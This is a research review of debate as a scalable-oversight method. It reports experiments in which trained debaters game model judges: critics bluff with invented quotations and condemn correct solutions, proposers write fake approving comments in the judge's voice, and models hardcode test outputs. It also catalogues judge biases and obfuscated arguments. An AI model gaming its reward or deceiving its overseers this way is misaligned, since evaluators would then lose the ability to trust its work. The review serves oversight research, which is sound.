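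One of their loopholes let a model pass by satisfying a few visible example tests. At first, most of the programs that passed only those tests were ordinary incorrect solutions. Programs that hardcoded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. This may be because hardcoding passes the tests reliably, while an incorrect solution passes by luck. Similarly, obfuscation overtakes tone in the toy model, so the first exploit to become common doesn't have to be the one that lasts.

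Honest improvement also competes with hacking. When Prime Intellect made the visible task almost impossible to score on, the hidden word took over by step 38, compared with step 77 when the task was moderately difficult and the model could keep improving at it. A debater that can gradually learn to solve its training problems has an alternative to bluffing, which the toy model omits by fixing honesty at 55%.

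### Exploits that work on many questions

If an emphatic tone persuades the judge on a geometry problem, it will probably also work on an algebra problem, so each win reinforces the same habit. A particular hidden flaw works on only one question. In each pass through 1,000 training questions, a debater practices the tone 1,000 times but gets only one chance to hide any particular flaw.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence on this from an August 2026 experiment. They repeated their training on a random 20% of the mathematics problems, with the other settings unchanged. They compared two kinds of run without a critic, one rewarded using an answer key and a single-player baseline rewarded by the judge. With less data, both raised their reward on the training problems faster and generalized worse to new ones, but the drop on new problems was much larger for the answer-key run.

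Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge, including by hacking it, carries over between questions more easily than learning to solve them. Their intuitive explanation is that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn from a few hackable questions how to hack the judge on many others.

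That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate judge errors. Some of the reward in the judge-scored run came from correct mathematics, and a model trained with an answer key on few problems may have memorized the answers. Kenton and colleagues saw the same difference between the two kinds of reward in their main experiment and wrote that they didn't understand it. They also didn't compare one kind of judge error with another, so the result supports the claim that exploits spread faster than skill much more strongly than the claim that bluffing spreads faster than obfuscation.

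By contrast, the research group EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless a prompt told them to look for exploits. *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, from adding a certain comment to tampering with the test inputs. EleutherAI suspects that the models didn't carry the habit of hacking from one problem to the next. The researchers then trained models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. Without a prompt to hack, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used about 25% of the new exploits, while the Qwen models used less than 5%. With such a prompt, the larger Qwen model and the smaller GPT-OSS model both found about 35%. So whether a model that has learned some exploits will use others depends partly on the model.

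How widely a model can use obfuscation also depends on what it learns. If it learns only the flaw in one argument about an iceberg, it can't reuse that flaw in a dispute over computer code. If it learns a method for building obfuscated arguments, it could use the method in both disputes and would have an exploit almost as general as tone.

### Arguments that work only when complete

A debater can win slightly more often by adding a little emphasis, then add more. Deliberate obfuscation seems to need several things at once, such as normal-sounding sub-claims and an argument too large to search. If a strategy helps a debater win only when six independent parts are present, and each part appears one time in ten, the full strategy will at first appear one time in a million.

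Wang and colleagues saw a mild version of this. When they simply asked their model to produce the rewarded features, it managed the special layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three. The layout also spread slowly after the model discovered it, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, whether the bonus was small or large.

But partial obfuscation may also help a debater. Suppose an argument contains a single false claim, and the judge has time to check ten claims at random. The judge catches the false claim 63% of the time if there are 16 claims, 31% if there are 32, and 16% if there are 64, so the debater benefits from each doubling. A debater that already defends wrong answers could therefore move towards obfuscation by adding one claim at a time, without having to discover the whole strategy at once. Early on, this would look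 like ordinary long-windedness, which is also the exploit that critics found first in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit.

### Reasons obfuscation could arrive early

The figure of one in a million is invented, and none of these experiments measured how often a starting model produces obfuscated arguments. Pretraining data contains many long, confident, mistaken arguments, so pretrained models may often produce convoluted ones. In the toy model, a starting share of about one in a thousand is enough for obfuscation to catch up with honesty at time 23, just as tone does, and then overtake both, so there is no period when tone leads.

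The amount of computation that obfuscation needs doesn't support the argument either. UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes obfuscation in recursive debates like those of Barnes and Christiano as a computationally efficient strategy for the dishonest side. Obfuscation may be rare because a convoluted argument must also reach a false conclusion and hide its flaw from a critic that is usually the same model as the proposer.

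MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes simple learning algorithms finding high-scoring behavior more or less by accident, but a model that can reason about its situation may look for it deliberately. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three of five models discovered a planted exploit while playing a series of text games, without any training. They often needed several games of winning and losing to find it, but after using it once they almost always used it again. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a model reasoning about how to exploit the grader at about step 103 of training, some 60 steps before it began hacking steadily.

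The sampling calculation is far less reassuring if the debater can plan, because a model that has read about obfuscated arguments could decide to try one in its first debate. Planning probably has less effect on the order in which the two failures appear. A debater that reasons about what the judge will accept has just as much reason to think of sounding confident and using bold type, which are easier to do. The exploits in both studies were also simple enough for a model to use as soon as it noticed them. A planner would go straight to obfuscation if it expected the judge to see through a bluff, so the time between the two failures should be shortest with a capable debater and a judge known to be careful.

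Debaters don't need to discover accidental obfuscation, as in the Bernoulli debate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of a proposer's solutions are correct, 36% contain errors the critic can find, and 4% contain errors that neither debater can find. That last 4% is already four times as common as the emphatic tone in the toy model.

Training would remove the errors that the critic can find. It wouldn't favor these hidden errors over correct solutions, since the judge can't tell the two apart and they win equally often. If nothing else changed, 94% of the remaining solutions would be correct, and the other 6% would have errors that neither debater could show. The share of hidden errors would be higher on questions too hard for the model, where there may be no correct solutions. Obfuscated arguments of this kind are present from the first step of training, alongside whatever easy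 exploits the debaters are learning.

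## How confidence, length, prior beliefs and selective quotation sway judges

In the toy model, an emphatic tone had a lead of 20 percentage points over honest play. Studies of real judges suggest that such tricks usually gain a debater less, and some that worked on model judges in 2024 now hurt debaters who use them.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test with people. Each of 369 participants read one debate between two language models about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by padding them, adding jargon, including logical fallacies or building on whatever information the judge saw first. The rewrites moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to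 14.2). In the toy model, a trick with that lead and a starting share of 1% would overtake honest play after about 53 time units instead of 23.

Debate training could produce a smaller or larger effect. The opponent's speeches stayed the same in every version, so the opponent never pointed out padding or fallacies to the judge. The researchers also kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none the other way, which favors stronger tricks. The human judges were close to guessing, which probably made them easy to sway. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall.

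### Confidence

A debater can exploit a judge's trust in confidence by stating every claim with more certainty than the evidence supports. The judge wrongly treats that certainty as a sign of knowledge. Doing so works with speakers who hedge when they are unsure, but not with a debater that sounds equally sure of everything.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested model judges by making one of two candidate answers more assertive. With an ordinary judging setup, this shifted the judges' outcome probabilities by 0.04–0.11. The paper's own protocol reduced the shift to 0.00–0.02. Another method increased it to 0.08–0.14, apparently because assertive answers scored too well on qualities such as fluency and authority. Asking a judge to score more qualities can therefore make it easier to sway with an assertive answer.

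Other emphatic styles make judges less likely to choose an answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models as judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, along with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were vulnerable to the same change. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also cut a typical decision model's accuracy, from 66% to 41%.

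A debater controls only its own text, so against judges like these it would learn to write unemotionally and cite little. An honest debater can write unemotionally just as easily, but judges may mark it down for citing a real source. Lukassen and colleagues tested only fake citations, some of them implausible, so they don't know whether the judges would punish real ones too. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, in which case the judges were partly right to mark them down.

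A confident manner seems to have only limited sway over human judges. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B face 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, where one side supports a motion and the other opposes it. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written which side. They generally gave the model higher scores for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same scores for convincingness, evidence and originality. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. If sounding confident were enough to win, the model should have done better, since its evidence was rated about as highly as its opponents'. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody varied confidence by itself, and the motions had no correct side that a confident debater could have obscured.

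A debater can counter an opponent's confident tone by sounding equally confident, which takes no effort and cancels the advantage, or by asking for the reason behind an unsupported claim. But if both debaters sound certain, the judge can no longer learn anything from tone, even when it used to be informative.

The usual fix is to tell the judge to ignore presentation, but this is unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard the order of the answers, and all eight decision models still changed some verdicts when the order was swapped. The OpenAI team's rule, which scores debaters on how accurate their probabilities are, is stronger, but it works only where someone eventually finds out which claims were true.

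### Length

Padding a speech with sentences that contain no new information exploits a judge who takes length as a sign of thoroughness. In the detective debates, padding had the largest estimated effect of the four rewrites, at 11.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the result is consistent with no effect. The padded speeches also contained one extra supporting reason, which may have swayed some readers.

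Results for model judges conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The largest bias was 0.010, though the paper warns that it used only one scoring rubric and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded answers mostly with filler. Three of its five judges preferred the expanded versions, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model leaned toward the originals, at −0.12. Those four judges did recognize completeness, preferring a full answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time.

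Newer judges are more likely to penalize padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, while all five language models from 2026 penalized it enough to reject some better answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar change in reward models, which give an answer a single score for use in training. On school mathematics problems, an older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was wordy, but only 50% when it was concise. Correcting the scores for length lowered the older model's accuracy to about 46% in both cases, so its apparent skill had come from favoring longer answers. The newer Skywork-Qwen-8B did better with concise correct answers (85%) than with wordy ones (71%).

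A debater trained against one of these newer judges would have a reason to be brief. That removes padding, but it puts an honest debater at a disadvantage when their case needs many steps. It could also favor a solution that skips the step where the mistake would show.

An opponent can point out that a long speech says little, and some evidence suggests this would help. In the detective debates, people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified it, and they may have just read more carefully. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict and didn't test a warning from the opponent. A warning also leaves the opponent fewer words to explain the actual mistake, which padding makes harder to find. Researchers usually limit padding by setting a word limit.

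### What the judge already believes

A debater can exploit the judge's prior beliefs by choosing an answer, or a way of presenting it, that fits them. The judge then shows confirmation bias, accepting weak evidence for the familiar view and demanding much more from the other side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models would side with the judge over their own beliefs without being trained to. They used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions on which four models gave stable opinions. Before each debate, they told the model that the judge was likely to disagree with it, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who sympathized with vigilantes. The models tended to choose the side that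 suited the judge rather than their own.

It is unclear whether the choice would have helped debaters win, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was told to stay objective. With that judge, debaters won more often when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments directly, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so these results don't measure accuracy. They do show that a model will pander when told what the judge thinks. In debate training, a model can learn this without being told, because the same frozen judge rules on thousands of debates and the reward gradually reveals what that judge tends to accept.

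*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied how firmly judges hold on to their beliefs when the debaters don't know the judge's opinion. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table gives the results for people and for several models that weren't told what to believe.

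| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. When people heard from a single adviser instead of two debaters, their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after), so the improvement in debate seems to have come from having an opponent.

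People look more correctable than models in the table partly because most of the models already knew most of the answers and had little to gain. The researchers therefore also told models to hold false beliefs. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. A model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions, so these figures probably overstate how stubborn a model judge would be about its own mistakes. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because reading both sides lowered its score by 25 points without any such instructions.

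More information doesn't reliably correct confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions and told them that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who searched online to check GPT-4's answers became more confident in them, including wrong ones. Recchia has since examined free-form debate with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

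An opponent can't copy an appeal to the judge's prior beliefs the way it can copy a confident tone, because the true answer may be the one the judge finds implausible. The opponent then has to change the judge's mind. The 16-point gain among people shows this is possible, but 42% of them were still wrong afterwards, and their beliefs about obscure technologies were probably not deeply held.

The usual fix is to use several judges with different opinions. The accuracy of people's combined vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident judges got more weight. Individuals gained only a few points less, so most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Letting people discuss the case first brought no further gain. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The loss came mainly from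 panels where two of the three judges started with the true general belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models.

### Selective quotation

Selective quotation means showing the judge a real passage that supports one's case and leaving out the part that doesn't. It misleads a judge who assumes that the passage is representative. This is only possible when the debaters can see text that the judge can't, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

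In that study, Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Two human debaters who had the story defended different answers to a judge who had never read it. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so the judge knew they came from the story. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the text.

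Checking quotes this way stops a debater from inventing a passage or changing its wording, but not from leaving out context. Suppose a story contains the sentence "I would have signed, had she asked", and the question is whether the narrator signed a contract willingly. A debater can quote "I would have signed", and the quote will pass the check. A quote will also pass if it is irrelevant or if the debater explains it wrongly.

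An opponent with the same text can fix this by quoting "had she asked". The judges in the study were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. Withheld evidence was significantly less common in debates.

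The opponent still has to find the right passage. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence available in the story. Judges also made mistakes. The categories below overlap and cover only about two dozen debates, so 8% is two cases.

| What went wrong for the judge | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
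| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater encouraged | 29% |
| Ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| Misread the question | 17% |
| Relied on superficial features of a debater's style | 13% |
| Ended the debate immediately after changing sides | 8% |
| Gave in to rhetoric | 8% |

False intuitions misled the judges here more than style or rhetoric did, even though the judges rarely started with an opinion. In 91% of debates, their initial estimate was between 45% and 55%. An appeal to what seems natural can evidently sway a judge who started with no view. Stopping too early should be the easiest error to fix. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round after the opening statements or after they change their minds, so that the other side can reply.

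Model judges can use quote checks too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instructed its judge to believe only explicit quotes and labeled any quote that wasn't in the text. This makes fabricated quotes useless, but it could also encourage the judge to give genuine quotes too much weight.

In an experiment described in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of those countries, but could ask another model whether particular claims were in them. A few of these checks made the judge's decisions worse.

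| Checks allowed | Dishonest side's win rate, 70B judge | Dishonest side's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The smaller judge mostly went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, then trusting that side more because the claim had passed. The larger judge more often came to distrust the honest side after the checking model wrongly called one of its claims false. Better checking would fix the second problem but not the first, which a dishonest debater could learn to cause on purpose by making many true but irrelevant claims. With 20 checks the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates, and a judge that can check every claim has little need for a debate.

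### Which exploits an opponent can neutralize

Selective quotation is the easiest of the four to rebut, because the opponent can quote the missing words from the source and the judge can verify them. Confidence is next, because an opponent can simply sound just as confident. Padding is harder, because replying to it uses up the opponent's space and the judge's attention. Appeals to prior belief are the hardest, because the judge may discount the evidence that would correct the mistake.

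The evidence is better for the two ends of this ranking than for the middle. Michael and colleagues compared judges who heard an opponent with judges who didn't when quotation was the main danger, and the 2026 study of prior beliefs did the same for people's opinions. The order of confidence and padding is based on how much effort a reply would take, since none of these studies let an opponent respond to either. The ranking also assumes that the opponent knows more than the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, on code and logic problems, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

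Different tricks work on people and on models. Padding may still help a debater with human judges, but it now tends to hurt with the newest models. Speaking order also affects people and models differently. People in the detective study chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the second speaker when debaters took turns. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts beyond chance for the two judge models they tested from 2024, but at most 6% for those from 2026.

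Model judges also tend to fail on the same questions. Nearly the same prompts changed the verdicts of the decision models and the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. Adding a second model to check the first may therefore give a developer less protection than expected, and a trick that a debater learns to use on one judge may work on others.

In most of these tests, irrelevant cues mainly affected close calls. They reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Debate training is meant for questions that the judge can't settle alone, so many of its verdicts will be close. Several cues also moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without reversing its choice. If that probability sets the reward, a debater gets a higher reward for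 using the cue, and someone who looks only at who won each debate won't notice.

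## What debaters learned in reinforcement learning runs

Researchers wrote the tricks in those studies and tried them on judges. A debater in training has to find its own tricks, guided only by which arguments earn a reward. Few experiments have trained debaters this way, and in most of them a model learned to fool the judge with simple tricks. When the debate had two sides, that model was usually the critic.

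### Quotation and repetition in 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first paper to show that training debaters made a judge more accurate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model played both debaters, who could read a short story and had to defend assigned answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers sampled two versions of each speech, estimated how confident each would leave the judge in that debater's answer at the end of the debate, and trained the model towards the more persuasive version. They used a variant of direct preference optimization, which learns from stored comparisons like these and is easier to run than standard reinforcement learning.

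Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also trained the same model as a lone persuader, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge sided with the untrained persuader in 36% of cases and with the trained one in about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

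Training increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96%. It reduced the number in the persuader's by 70%, though that figure was noisy, and 98% of the quotations in the persuader's second speech were repeated from its first. The persuader had apparently also learned some quirks of the training judge, because its success with that judge had a correlation of only 0.51 with its success with a different judge, GPT-4o, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

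Refutation contributed little to the debaters' better result. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches from two persuaders who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing evidence for both sides, so this experiment hardly tested whether a critic can catch a lie. It also couldn't show whether training makes a model choose true answers, because the debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend.

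### Critics who attack every solution

In an experiment from July 2026, a proposer wrote its own solution to a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacked it, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from 2024. The longer of the two formats had four turns, with the proposer able to answer the critique before the critic replied last.

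Each training step used 512 debates, eight for each of 64 questions, and a run lasted 100 steps. A run therefore included 51,200 debates, the same number of attempts as in the earlier sampling calculation, so a strategy that occurs once in a million attempts would probably never have appeared.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training and ended between the accuracy of a single-player baseline rewarded by the same judge and that of a model trained with the answer key. But after about 50 steps of the four-turn format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss the experiment alongside their own, say that accuracy rose while reward hacking worsened.

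As in the earlier table, the proposer could keep improving as long as correct solutions won more often than wrong ones. Training compared the proposer's eight attempts at each question with one another, so a small difference in win rate was enough even if it lost nearly every debate. The proposer would stop improving only if the critic learned to get every solution rejected.

The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly insisting that they were inadequate, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the four-turn format, it also learned to tell the judge at first that the solution looked correct, and then to call it wrong in the final turn. The proposer can't rebut this attack because it comes after the proposer's last turn. The reversal may also make the critic look fair-minded.

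Both habits are easy exploits, because the same words could be used against any solution. The newer judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues marked answers down for emotional wording, but that finding may not apply to the harsh tone here. Llama 3.1 8B is older than most of those judges, and the emotion was directed at someone else's answer. A judge could mark the critic down for its tone and still become less confident in the solution.

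A stronger judge, a Qwen3-30B model, could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start. It too came to reject more correct solutions as training went on, though more gradually and to a lesser degree than the weaker judge. High accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate when a critic is trained against it.

Much of this follows from the rules, which gave the critic no separate reason to be honest and let it speak last in both formats. A different model trained under the same rules would probably learn something similar.

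The evidence has other weaknesses. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve and critique most of the problems well. They think this is why the researchers limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, a little under 600 words. If so, part of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to reason within a tight limit. A critic under this limit will also miss more real mistakes, which makes bluffing more attractive.

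### A proposer who speaks for the judge

The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a debater that still had much room to improve. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the researchers set half aside for testing. Each debater could reason privately before writing, and the judge and the opponent saw only the finished text.

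The debater learned both roles at once. For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random, such as the critique. It generated the earlier turns once and kept them fixed, had the model write several versions of the chosen turn, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. The model learned only from the differences between those versions. In two-turn debates, about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions and the other half trained it to write critiques. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two roles stable.

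In the single-player baseline, the judge's prompt included instructions to ignore persuasive language and a reminder that an absent opponent, Bob, would win if the answer was wrong. The proposer's reward rose during training anyway, while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell.

The proposer learned to insert made-up comments into its solutions in which the judge or Bob seemed to approve of the work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

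One published transcript shows how little these wins required. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed afterwards? The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile. It had assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and gets typed first. In fact the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, so the right answer is

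Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 448 + 256 = 704,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 7 and C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven.

A critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence. But the proposer wrote the critic's part itself, claiming that "Bob can't find flaws", then added an explanation on the judge's behalf and said several times that it was confident. The real judge restated the argument, called it sound and ruled for the proposer. The judge's summary mistakenly said that the secretary typed letter 9 last, when the proposer had said first.

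The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. Its weights never changed, so the shorter evaluations must have been caused by the text it was given. A judge may reason less when a solution already contains a verdict.

Kenton and colleagues don't report how common impersonation was at the start of training, so how fast it spread can't show how fast rare exploits spread. It may not have been very rare. The proposer's instructions told it to expect scrutiny from Bob and a judge who would rely on its explanation, so it had reason to plan for what each would say. The comments inserted in the transcript read like private planning that ended up in the visible answer. If a few such comments appeared by accident and the proposer won, training could have reinforced them.

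Impersonation works on any question, so Arcadia Alignment couldn't detect this kind of trick with best-of-n selection. It did find a milder version of the problem on ten programming questions, where selecting the answers a judge rated highest raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. So a lone proposer doesn't hack the judge on every kind of task, at least under light optimization.

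### Long critiques and invented quotations

Adding a critic stopped the impersonation but led to new exploits. In preliminary debates, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The starting model could solve nearly two thirds of the problems, so the critic must have been beating many correct solutions.

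Kenton and colleagues attribute those wins to the judge's preference for longer text. The newest judges in the earlier tests tended to penalize padding, but those tests padded an answer, while this critic listed objections to someone else's. Each objection gives the judge another reason to reject the solution, and one convincing objection is enough. The researchers didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of objections.

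A later limit of 150 words per critique kept the critic from dominating. Even then, the critic's instructions had little lasting influence. One version of the prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. But because the reward favored rejections, by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

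In a separate set of runs, Kenton and colleagues made the judge easier to fool by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem for itself. The critic then turned mostly to what they call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations from the proposer's solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put these claims in bold type and capital letters. Its valid critiques were almost always about copying errors.

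The invented quotations are striking because the judge was given the whole solution and could have checked them against it. With so little room to reason, it apparently didn't. Software that compares each quotation with the solution, like the quote checks in the earlier reading-comprehension debates, would have caught them all.

In three-turn debates with the same weak judge, the proposer could reply to the critic, and it also used bold type, capitals and accusations against its opponent. One transcript from about a third of the way through training is milder. The critic has found no error, so it asks the judge to look carefully at a derivative that is in fact correct. The proposer replies that the critic "misrepresents" its argument and that the objection is baseless, and the judge rightly accepts the solution. The judge's verdicts were more accurate with the extra turn, but Kenton and colleagues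 say neither debater behaved as they had hoped.

They conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless the designers restrict the players. Their experiments support this for critics on mathematics problems, and the Qwen runs suggest the same. In the discussion accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues describe people's role in future training as designing the rules, auditing the results and revising the protocol. Such an audit would catch the exploits in these runs.

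### Why it is usually the critic

The table lists the main exploits from these experiments.

| Setup | Who used the exploit | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone Llama 3 persuader | Persuader | Repeated the same quotations | By the end of training |
| Qwen3-30B debaters, four turns | Critic | Condemned solutions without a real objection; agreed first, then attacked | After about 50 of 100 steps |
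| Lone Gemini proposer | Proposer | Wrote approving comments as the judge or the critic | In 90% of outputs by 30% of training |
| Gemini debaters, no word limit | Critic | Wrote much longer critiques | Soon after training began |
| Gemini debaters, weakened judge | Critic | Invented quotations and misreadings | Not reported |
| Gemini debaters, weakened judge, with rebuttal | Both | Bluffed as above; used capitals and accusations in rebuttals | Not reported |

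Proposers exploited the judge most when they had no opponent. When there was an opponent, the critic did most of the exploiting, which the rewards may explain. A proposer can always try to win by solving the problem, but a critic can't win honestly when the solution is correct, and correct solutions become more common as the proposer improves. If the share of correct solutions rises from 60% to 75%, the share of debates the critic can win honestly falls from 40% to 25%.

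Kenton and colleagues saw this difference directly when they instructed the proposer to solve each problem privately, plan a subtle mistake and then present a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the proposer followed these instructions, often clumsily. In one case it showed that none of the values it had tried worked, then gave 1,024 as its answer. In another it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. With training it stopped following the instructions and solved the problems properly, and its best accuracy was about as high as that of a proposer with ordinary instructions.

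The critic, by contrast, did not become more honest with training. In runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told it to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. It invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the judge believed them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as against an ordinary critic, though the judge's verdicts were worse.

The critic also stopped improving sooner than the proposer. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in the same run, using the standard judge and a 100-word limit. Later critics did better than earlier ones only during roughly the first quarter of training, while proposers kept improving until about 40%. After that, neither side made consistent progress, and they didn't cycle through tricks and counter-tricks. A critic with 100 words and a judge that reasons for itself may run out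 of easy ways to win.

### Little room for obfuscated arguments

No obfuscated arguments were reported in these experiments. The proposer instructed to hide a mistake came closest to attempting one, but it gave up because solving the problem was an easier way to win. That is encouraging, but a single planned error differs greatly from an obfuscated argument, because the proposer knew where its mistake was and the critic, being the same model, had a fair chance of spotting it.

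The debates were also too short to leave much room for obfuscated arguments. In the Qwen experiment, a turn could contain at most 768 tokens. If each claim takes 25 tokens, a solution can contain about 30 claims. If one of them is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find it a third of the time. Barnes and Christiano's argument trees were much larger because each round expanded a claim from the round before, and a two- or four-turn debate about a whole solution can't do that for long.

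Length was less of an obstacle to obfuscated arguments in the Gemini experiment, where the word limit applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to solutions. The subject matter was a bigger obstacle because each problem had a single short answer, which the standard judge could often work out. A debater gains little from a long, confusing argument if the judge can ignore it and do the calculation. The weakened judge couldn't do the calculation, but it was so easy to bluff that neither debater needed more elaborate arguments.

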